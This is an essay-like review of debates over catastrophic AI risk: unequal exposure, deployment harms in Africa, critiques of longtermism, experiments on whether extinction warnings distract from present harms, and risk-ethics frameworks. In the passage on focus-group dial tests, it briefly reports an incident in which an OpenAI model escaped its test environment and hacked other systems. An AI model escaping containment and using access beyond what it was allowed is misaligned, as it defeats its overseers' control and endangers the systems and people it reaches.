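People also talk of a danger to "humanity" when they mean disasters much smaller than extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, and treats existential risk as one part of catastrophic risk. Eight million deaths would be 0.1% of the world's population, so wealth and geography could greatly affect who died. Even existential risk is wider than extinction, because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent world dictatorship could cause that loss while leaving the dictator better off than everyone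 else.

| Outcome | Who is exposed | Who loses most | What helps people cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Everyone equally | Nothing |
| Permanent rule by a few | Everyone except the rulers | People whom the rulers dislike | Usefulness to the rulers |
| Collapse of power and trade | Nearly everyone | People without savings, stores or land | Wealth, at least for a while |
| An engineered epidemic that kills millions | Most people | People far from hospitals and vaccines | Early doses, work from home |

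Some of the very rich are already planning for the case in the third row. *A bunker of one's own* describes how they organise to flee and shelter from a collapse, which its author expects to be gradual unless there is a nuclear war. A bunker is useful only if the disaster leaves a world they can return to. But Chakrabarty's appeal to self-interest works only if the rich believe they cannot escape. If enough of them think they can, rightly or wrongly, they have less reason to pay for prevention.

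Extinction would also leave people with unequal reasons to run the risk in the first place. Suppose that developing AI quickly brings a person a gain G if it goes well and a loss D if it ends in extinction, which has probability p. The gamble is worth taking for that person if

p < G / (G + D).

Let D be 100 for everyone. Someone who stands to gain 1 should accept a risk of up to about 1%, while someone who stands to gain 10 should accept up to about 9%. At a risk of 5%, the two would disagree about whether to go ahead, although both would die in the same catastrophe.

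Everyone has a large stake in preventing extinction, which is enough to justify calling it a common danger. But the stakes may be unequal in an epidemic or a blackout, and people who face the same death may want different policies.

### Harms that depend on where a system is used

Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that the dangers of frontier models deserve serious attention but criticizes what safety bodies measure. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), written just after the UN's Geneva dialogue, distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how and where institutions use it. Her examples include credit scoring that quietly excludes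 informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

Safety institutes mostly test models. Critics argue that whether a system harms people depends partly on the institution that uses it and the society around it, which tests of the model alone cannot examine. The same model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do serious harm in another country.

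Orembo adds that the usual safeguards assume the places adopting them have working courts, regulators with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press able to uncover failures. A transparency report, for example, protects people only if somebody can act on it.

Small weaknesses in each institution compound quickly. Suppose a scoring system wrongly refuses somebody a loan. To get a remedy, the applicant must find out why, make a complaint, get a hearing and win an order that the lender obeys. In a country where each step has an 80% chance of success, 41% of victims get a remedy. In a country where each step has a 40% chance, fewer than 3% do. The model and the developer's transparency report could be identical in both countries.

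Orembo supports the argument with the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel presented in Geneva. The panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. In one of its examples, translation systems had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". At the same meeting, Costa Rica's science minister said that where AI infrastructure is concentrated, evidence about its risks is concentrated too. That makes the problem hard to correct, because a country that cannot test imported systems has little evidence to back a request that others test for different things.

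The translation error is not only a deployment problem, because a tester who spoke the language could have found it before anyone released the system. A wider range of model tests would help with such errors, but no model test will reveal that a welfare office refuses to hear appeals. Answering Orembo's objection requires broader testing in some cases and stronger public institutions in others, and the two have very different costs.

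A related complaint is that a system can do harm without visibly malfunctioning. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with race or gender. The software has no obvious bug, and nobody has hacked it. The applicant usually has to prove discrimination, but the evidence is inside a system that gives no reasons for its decisions. Deepak P argues that people debating AI safety have shown little interest in making companies disclose their code and data, the objectives they set for a system or the grounds for each decision. As a result, a company could describe a discriminatory system as safe.

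He also thinks that talk of AI safety has already shifted European law away from the safety of people, but he relies on a change of wording between a 2021 draft and a 2023 press release, which is weak evidence of a change in the law itself. AI safety can also include discrimination, as it does in Blomquist and colleagues' definition. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of how the best-funded institutes spend their time.

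Defenders of frontier testing can answer that model risks also reach countries that build no models. Beck noted that Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry but lost trees to other countries' pollution. Similarly, criminals could use a model built in California to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, and a virus that AI helped design could infect someone who has never used a computer. The weak institutions that Orembo describes would make such an attack worse, because a hospital without backup systems or security staff takes longer to recover. Poorer countries may therefore benefit from frontier testing at least as much as rich ones do.

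This is a good reason for African governments to want frontier models tested, and Kenya has joined the international network of safety institutes. But it does not justify testing only for those dangers, because a hospital that escapes a cyberattack can still give a patient the wrong medicine after a bad translation.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Other critics argue that a small number of philosophers, researchers and executives, most of them in rich Western countries, defined "existential risk", and that their definition depends on moral views most people probably do not share. If so, a policy to reduce existential risk, as they define it, serves a minority's values even when everyone involved sincerely believes that it serves humanity.

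Cremer and Kemp (2024) give the fullest version of this criticism in *Democratising Risk*, which first circulated as a paper in 2021. They trace the field's main definitions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. That potential, for Bostrom, includes reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humans lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress, this definition would count that as an existential catastrophe, as it would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

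They call the outlook behind this definition the techno-utopian approach and identify three beliefs in it. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in developing beyond present human nature. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

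Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people hold this combination is suggestive but indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey measures what the general public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that. They also say that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. They suggest separating the study of what could cause extinction from the ethics of why it would be bad, so that people with different values can use the same research.

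Jecker and colleagues make a similar criticism of the philosopher William MacAskill, who asks readers to imagine living the life of every person who has ever lived or ever will, and regards this as the standpoint of all humanity. They answer that longtermism's spokespeople are not diverse enough to represent everyone, and that most come from the technology industry and the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that more than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none from Africa or South America.

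As an alternative, they point to ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic of solidarity that allows some partiality towards people alive now. But they also cite work on African philosophy that treats past, present and future generations as one community. Drawing on more moral traditions might therefore change the reasons for protecting future people without making that protection less important.

How does a particular moral view come to look like a neutral one? Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, blame the arithmetic. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so a calculation that begins with extinction seems to take no side. Yet Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion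 is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ lives,

or ten million, more than almost any hospital programme could save. A right not to suffer discrimination does not appear in the sum at all. Loi and colleagues call this an "illusion of neutrality", and suspect that it suits large AI companies.

Even the choice of a worst case depends on who is choosing. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people judge AI's dangers against their own idea of intelligence, which differs between, for example, ubuntu thought and American AI companies. They worry that poorer countries will have to accept foreign systems and foreign rules, and will lack the standing to describe harms in their own terms.

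Talk of humanity sometimes conveys hardly any values. Blaszczyk (2025) recounts in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that the second Trump administration made "human flourishing" an aim of a strongly deregulatory policy. OpenAI appealed to freedom and democracy when it asked for permissive copyright rules, while the Motion Picture Association invoked human creativity and free speech to ask for stricter ones. When such words can support opposing positions, they don't help anyone decide between them. Blaszczyk adds that some human-centred laws have had an effect, since otherwise lobbyists would not be trying to destroy them.

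The most direct reply is that people can fear extinction without accepting longtermism. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never come into existence are not wronged by it, but that argument doesn't apply to people who already exist. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction. The 2023 statement mentions extinction but not technological maturity, so a Kantian, a Catholic and a utilitarian could all sign it.

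The reply is less convincing once someone has to set priorities. People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how many present injustices to tolerate to make it slightly less likely. The answer depends heavily on the number of future people and on whether rights can be traded against that number. People need a forum for that disagreement, and critics of universal language have reasons to want a global one. Gwagwa and Mollema expect that failure to agree on common rules would mainly benefit the countries that produce AI and do the most harm to marginalised people elsewhere.

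### Price's reply to *Nature*

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which called talk of existential risk fearmongering. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused the editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it.

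His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, managers at the company that supplied the boosters overruled their own engineers, and the launch went ahead. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

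Price suggests that the safety standard for a threat to the whole species should be at least as strict as the one for commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Even a one in ten million chance of killing everyone would mean 800 expected deaths among people now alive.

The burden of proof is therefore heavier for people who want to set the danger aside. They must be extremely confident that it is not credible, whereas people who want attention for it need only show that it is. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that confident.

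Critics can object that the probabilities are guesses. Loi and colleagues complain that estimates of AI catastrophe are expert opinions, unlike the frequencies found by tossing a coin many times. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers have to use the judgements available, since doing nothing is also a decision. He responds to the worry that any sufficiently terrible story could then stop any project by saying that many experts' estimates of AI disaster are far from tiny.

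The comparison with *Challenger* is imperfect because its engineers were warning against their employer's wishes, whereas some of the people who warn about AI run the companies that sell it. Jecker and colleagues call this a conflict of interest. It is a reason to discount those people's warnings, but it applies less to academics, or to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the danger.

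Price's rule covers when to take a danger seriously, not how much to spend on it. It does not justify neglecting present harms, which he wants the same community to address. His argument does not settle the empirical question of whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from those harms. Most of the critics he might seem to be answering would accept the rule. Jecker and colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that includes existential risk, and Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously.

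### Catastrophe by accumulation

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) challenges the assumption that the two sets of concerns are separate.

In the usual picture, which the paper calls decisive, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative picture, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

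Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made people distrust the news, and surveillance has made them distrust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash. People riot and don't believe official instructions, which slows repairs. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without these existing problems, the same cyberattack might have caused only a brief crisis.

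Loi and colleagues sketch a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, coordination then fails, and people become unable to deal with existential threats. They complain that longtermists pay little attention to such chains because the chains are hard to model. By Price's rule, this one also deserves attention unless somebody can show that it is extremely unlikely.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed and humanity has survived every time. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh offers no probability for the scenario and calls for computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

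If it is even fairly plausible that AI's social harms could accumulate into collapse, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to worry about disinformation and mass unemployment. People who care mainly about those harms also have a reason to worry about collapse. This partly resolves the disagreement over which harms count. But the argument gives less reason to worry about people whose injuries have no wider effects, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications.

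The two kinds of catastrophe also call for different institutions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative kind, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could miss early signs of trouble in countries that have nobody to collect the data, and Orembo says many African countries are in that position now.

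## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Several of the critics who object to talk of "humanity" add that it does practical damage, because warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about harms AI causes now. In the individual version of this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone may care less about a biased hiring system. In the institutional version, newspapers, foundations and parliaments have limited space, money and time, and may devote them to extinction risk even while the public still worries about bias.

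Warnings of extinction could distract institutions from present harms without distracting individuals, or the reverse. For example, voters may care about biased hiring as much as ever while the committee that would have written a law against it spends its year on frontier models. Experiments can test the effect on individuals fairly directly. To study the effect on institutions, researchers have to use counts of articles, grants and bills, which are much harder to interpret.

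### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw individuals' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the data.

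Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood (within ten years) and impact. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows.

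| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
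| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If the headlines had no effect, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the adjusted p-values are a stricter test.

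Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive. If anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms, though only the rise in the first study is statistically significant. The exception is in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance. The distraction hypothesis predicts a fall like this, which might happen because a biased hiring system seems less serious when compared with extinction.

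The third study did not replicate the earlier result. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42. In May, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, and half of the participants were British. In June, all participants were American and rated every statement. Given these differences, a small effect remains possible in some settings, but chance seems the more likely explanation for the earlier result.

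Participants in the third study already thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

### What one sitting can show

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people worry less about other harms within the next few minutes. They are weaker evidence about attention over a year. People can raise their rating for extinction without lowering their rating for bias, but someone with one free evening a week for campaigning has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the harms, which is closer to a real choice, but their main test relies on the ratings.

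The control group had also lived through months of news about AI and extinction before February 2024. If that coverage had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiment could not have detected the effect.

Two smaller studies confirm that a single warning can change minds, but they are weaker evidence on whether warnings distract from present harms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on how far developers are responsible for harm, and on whether AI will replace human workers, hardly changed. The data were about three times as probable if views on developers had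 not changed as if they had, and seven times as probable if views on job replacement had not changed. So these readers did not come to hold companies less responsible or stop expecting AI to take over jobs, although the study compared their answers only with their own earlier ones.

The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers 89 people who attended a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, assuming AI development continues unimpeded. Most were already worried before the talk, and the surveys did not measure concern about present harms.

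### Which messages move people

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that extinction warnings barely hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times.

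Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked slightly higher among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of the six. But this method measures only relative appeal. Some theme has to finish last even if every message persuades people, and there was no control group that read no messages. The result can help a campaigner choose a leaflet, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages made anybody care less about jobs.

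Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that concerns about present harms and about catastrophe can support each other. The firm played scripts to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The script that worked best began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. In the first round, warnings from AI executives failed to convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. In the second, the firm replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and this worked much better. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These results are tentative and need further research, because focus groups are small and the firm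 changed several things in the script between rounds.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long these effects last. Its survey, run in October and November 2024, covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either no statement or an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The optimistic version promised new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

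| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Among participants given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement therefore changed people's opinions without making them more willing to act on them. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Any effect of a single extinction headline probably fades as quickly. If warnings do distract individuals, they more likely do so through repetition, which none of these experiments tested.

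### Shared danger against unequal danger

None of these experiments compares a message that everyone shares the danger with a message that some people bear more of it, so the main complaint about the common-interest framing remains untested. A message about extinction and a message about bias can't test it because they differ in the harm they describe as well as in who suffers it. Trippenbach and colleagues' themes of existential risk and inequality also differ in both ways. Battiston and colleagues varied how good or bad the economic news was, not who would bear the losses.

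FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) comes closest. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, worked with 8,255 people, 7,867 of them in survey experiments. It ran those experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, before the public statement on extinction. Many of its messages contain both ideas. One says that society must make AI "helpful for all of us" and that Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most from its misuse. If that message persuades someone, there is no way to tell which half persuaded them.

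A more informative pair of messages compares AI to an echo. In one, AI echoes the biases of society; in the other, it echoes the interests of the powerful, who have lots of control while "the rest of us have very little". Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher among people who read the first message than in a control group that read nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 6.5% higher among those who read the second. Naming unequal power may make a warning more effective, but FrameWorks compared each message only with the control group, not with the other message. Neither message presents AI as a danger that everyone shares.

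A proper test would describe the same hazard, with the same odds, to two groups. Both would read that everybody is at risk, but one would also read who stands to lose most. Researchers would then ask both groups how much they would pay for protection, who else should pay and whom to protect first. Either side of the debate could turn out to be wrong, since people might become more generous on learning that others are worse off, or they might decide that the danger is somebody else's problem.

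### What would count as displacement?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against the simple hypothesis that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms. It adds that the results don't settle how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

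Displacement means that an institution does less about present harms than it would have done without the warnings, so neither a falling share of attention nor a rising total is enough to show whether it has happened. Suppose a newspaper ran 40 articles a month on present harms and 10 on extinction before the warnings, and now runs 50 on each. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, although the number has risen. But the whole subject has grown, and if the paper would have run 70 articles on present harms without the warnings, they displaced 20.

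Better evidence would come from cases where an organisation visibly moved limited money or time from present harms to catastrophic risks. For example, a foundation might close its programme on discrimination to open one on catastrophe, or a committee might shelve a privacy bill to make time for one on frontier models. Researchers could also compare places that had similar booms in AI but where warnings of extinction were more or less common.

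Warnings of extinction can also draw attention away from present harms without shifting any funding, in ways that counts of articles or grants would not detect. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), people who assume superintelligence is coming let that assumption constrain every other policy choice, when they should treat its arrival as something policy can influence.

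### News coverage

Newspapers write far more about present harms than about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that described negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
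|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk had its largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and its smallest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The analysis also left out most of the articles Allaham and colleagues had found, because of paywalls and dead links.

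These numbers give little support to the claim that extinction has taken over the news. But they are a single total for almost three years, so they do not show whether coverage of present harms slowed when the warnings began. Splitting the sample at May 2023 would help show this. A count also gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item about a chatbot.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the language of warning became about three times as common. But much of this language was vague. Articles referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones, so the rise could reflect fear of extinction, of fraud or of both. Still, the comparison suggests that total coverage of danger can grow, so more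 coverage of one kind need not mean less of another.

### Grants

Funding for AI safety is growing fast. Four funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the OpenAI Foundation, gave a combined $490 million or so in 2025 and expect to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

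Funding figures for work on present harms are less reliable. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post for a company that helps people find grants, mentions half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics and governance. If they spent it over five years, that would be $100 million a year, a small fraction of what the safety funders expect to give. But the categories overlap, since the same post counts $40 million from Open Philanthropy as money for responsible AI.

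A gap this wide shows what donors prefer, but it does not show that one field took the other's money. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the safety field to a small group of private donors with close ties to transhumanism and, later, effective altruism. Such donors may never have intended to fund work on algorithmic discrimination. If they had not given to AI safety, they might have given to global health, so the people who missed out on the money could have no connection to AI. Coefficient Giving compares AI safety with climate change, which received far more philanthropy in 2023, roughly $9 billion to $15 billion. That is a reason to think AI safety has room to grow, but the comparison comes from the field's largest funder.

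Expertise may be scarcer than money. A foundation can raise more funds, but an engineer who spends a year testing whether models can help build weapons cannot spend that year testing a welfare system. Counting grants does not show when work on one problem takes experts away from another.

### Laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into four claimed effects of talking about extinction: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT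 is a simpler explanation for the rise than talk of extinction, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, although they allow some trade-offs may exist. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the examples.

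The examples do refute the idea that lawmakers have abandoned present harms. Campos and Schiff likewise note that government documents on AI very often include long sections on ethics. But a list of signed bills omits any that legislators dropped or delayed while the vetoed bill took up months of hearings and lobbying. One would need to count those to know how much the vetoed bill held up other legislation. Swoboda and colleagues discuss prominent cases and do not attempt such a count.

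They concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That division of labour works where somebody else is dealing with the local harms. Britain has regulators for discrimination and data protection who can carry on while ministers discuss extinction. In a country where the same few officials cover all of AI policy, spending a week at a summit on frontier models takes them away from their other work.

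## Who is exposed to AI risks, who benefits and who decides?

In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed a way to examine the ethics of any risk, using examples from the railways. Their three-party model distinguishes between people who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide whether to run it. The roles can overlap. A mountaineer who plans her own climb has all three roles, while a family living below a badly built dam may only be exposed to the risk.

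The model includes seven questions about how the roles relate. Suppose an American company is about to release a frontier AI model that is very good at programming, and therefore also at finding weaknesses in other people's computers.

| Question | Release of the model |
|---|---|
| How far do the people exposed also benefit? | Customers do. A patient may not, if criminals use the model to shut down her hospital. |
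| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | It looks doubtful. The company and its customers gain most, while criminals can attack anyone with outdated software. |
| Could compensation or redistribution make it fairer? | Partly. Money can replace stolen savings but not a life, and victims would struggle to prove which model the criminals used. |
| How far do the people exposed make the decision? | Customers can refuse to use the model. Others have a say only through a government with power over the company. |
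| Do they have all the relevant information? | No. The company runs most of the tests and chooses much of what to publish. |
| Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or consult? | Yes, including small children and people not yet born. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes. The company earns money from the release, and a delay could cost it customers. |

The most troubling arrangement is one in which a company decides when to release an AI system, collects the gains and bears little of the damage. The company then has a reason to release too early, even if everyone who works there is honest. Extinction is a partial exception, since the executives would die too. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, a later version of the method, has analysts look for problematic combinations of roles before they examine distribution, rights and power.

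Whether an AI release is acceptable depends on how its gains and losses are weighed. Like the Hicks-Kaldor standard, conventional risk analysis accepts an option if the total gains exceed the total losses, whoever bears them. If a release benefits 900 people by 10 each and imposes an expected loss of 20 on each of 100 others, it passes with a net gain of 9,000 − 2,000 = 7,000. The ethics of clinical trials is much stricter, because it requires the benefits to each participant to outweigh the risks to that same participant. The release fails this standard for each of the 100 people who bear the expected loss.

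The stricter test would forbid nearly everything if applied literally, since every car on the road puts some pedestrian at risk without benefiting them. A more workable test is whether people are better off overall, given the whole exchange of risks over time. Pedestrians also ride in buses and eat food that came by lorry, so they may be better off with traffic than without it. Similarly, an office worker in Toronto who faces AI-assisted fraud but uses AI all day may be better off with AI. A farmer who has no phone and whose clinic has bought a faulty diagnostic system is probably not better off.

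### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries who is vulnerable and who should act. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about.

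For each risk, they scored the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5. Vulnerability meant how exposed an actor is and how much harm it would suffer. Responsibility combined an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. "Affected stakeholders" are people affected by AI decisions even if they never use AI themselves, such as loan applicants. Across most of the risks, the median scores were as follows.

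| Actor | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| AI users | 4–5 | 3 or less |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power, cloud services and data | 2 | lower than developers |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4–5 for responsibility. Infrastructure providers looked more vulnerable to a few risks, including cyberattacks and environmental harm.

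It is normal for the people in danger to be different from the people in charge of safety. Saeri and colleagues point out that airline passengers die in crashes, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. In aviation, compulsory standards and legal liability give the people in charge strong reasons to take care. Saeri and colleagues describe comparable mechanisms for AI as new or absent. Passengers also choose to fly and benefit from the trip, whereas an applicant rejected by a bank's software neither chose the software nor benefited from it.

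Some of the experts disputed these ratings. One argued that users should bear more of the responsibility for discrimination, and compared AI to knives, which manufacturers would make blunt if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another thought cloud providers should bear more of it, because many developers just switch on the provider's tool for detecting bias and trust that it works. The categories also overlap. Google builds general-purpose models and sells cloud computing, so the survey's least vulnerable actor and one of its most responsible actors can be the same company.

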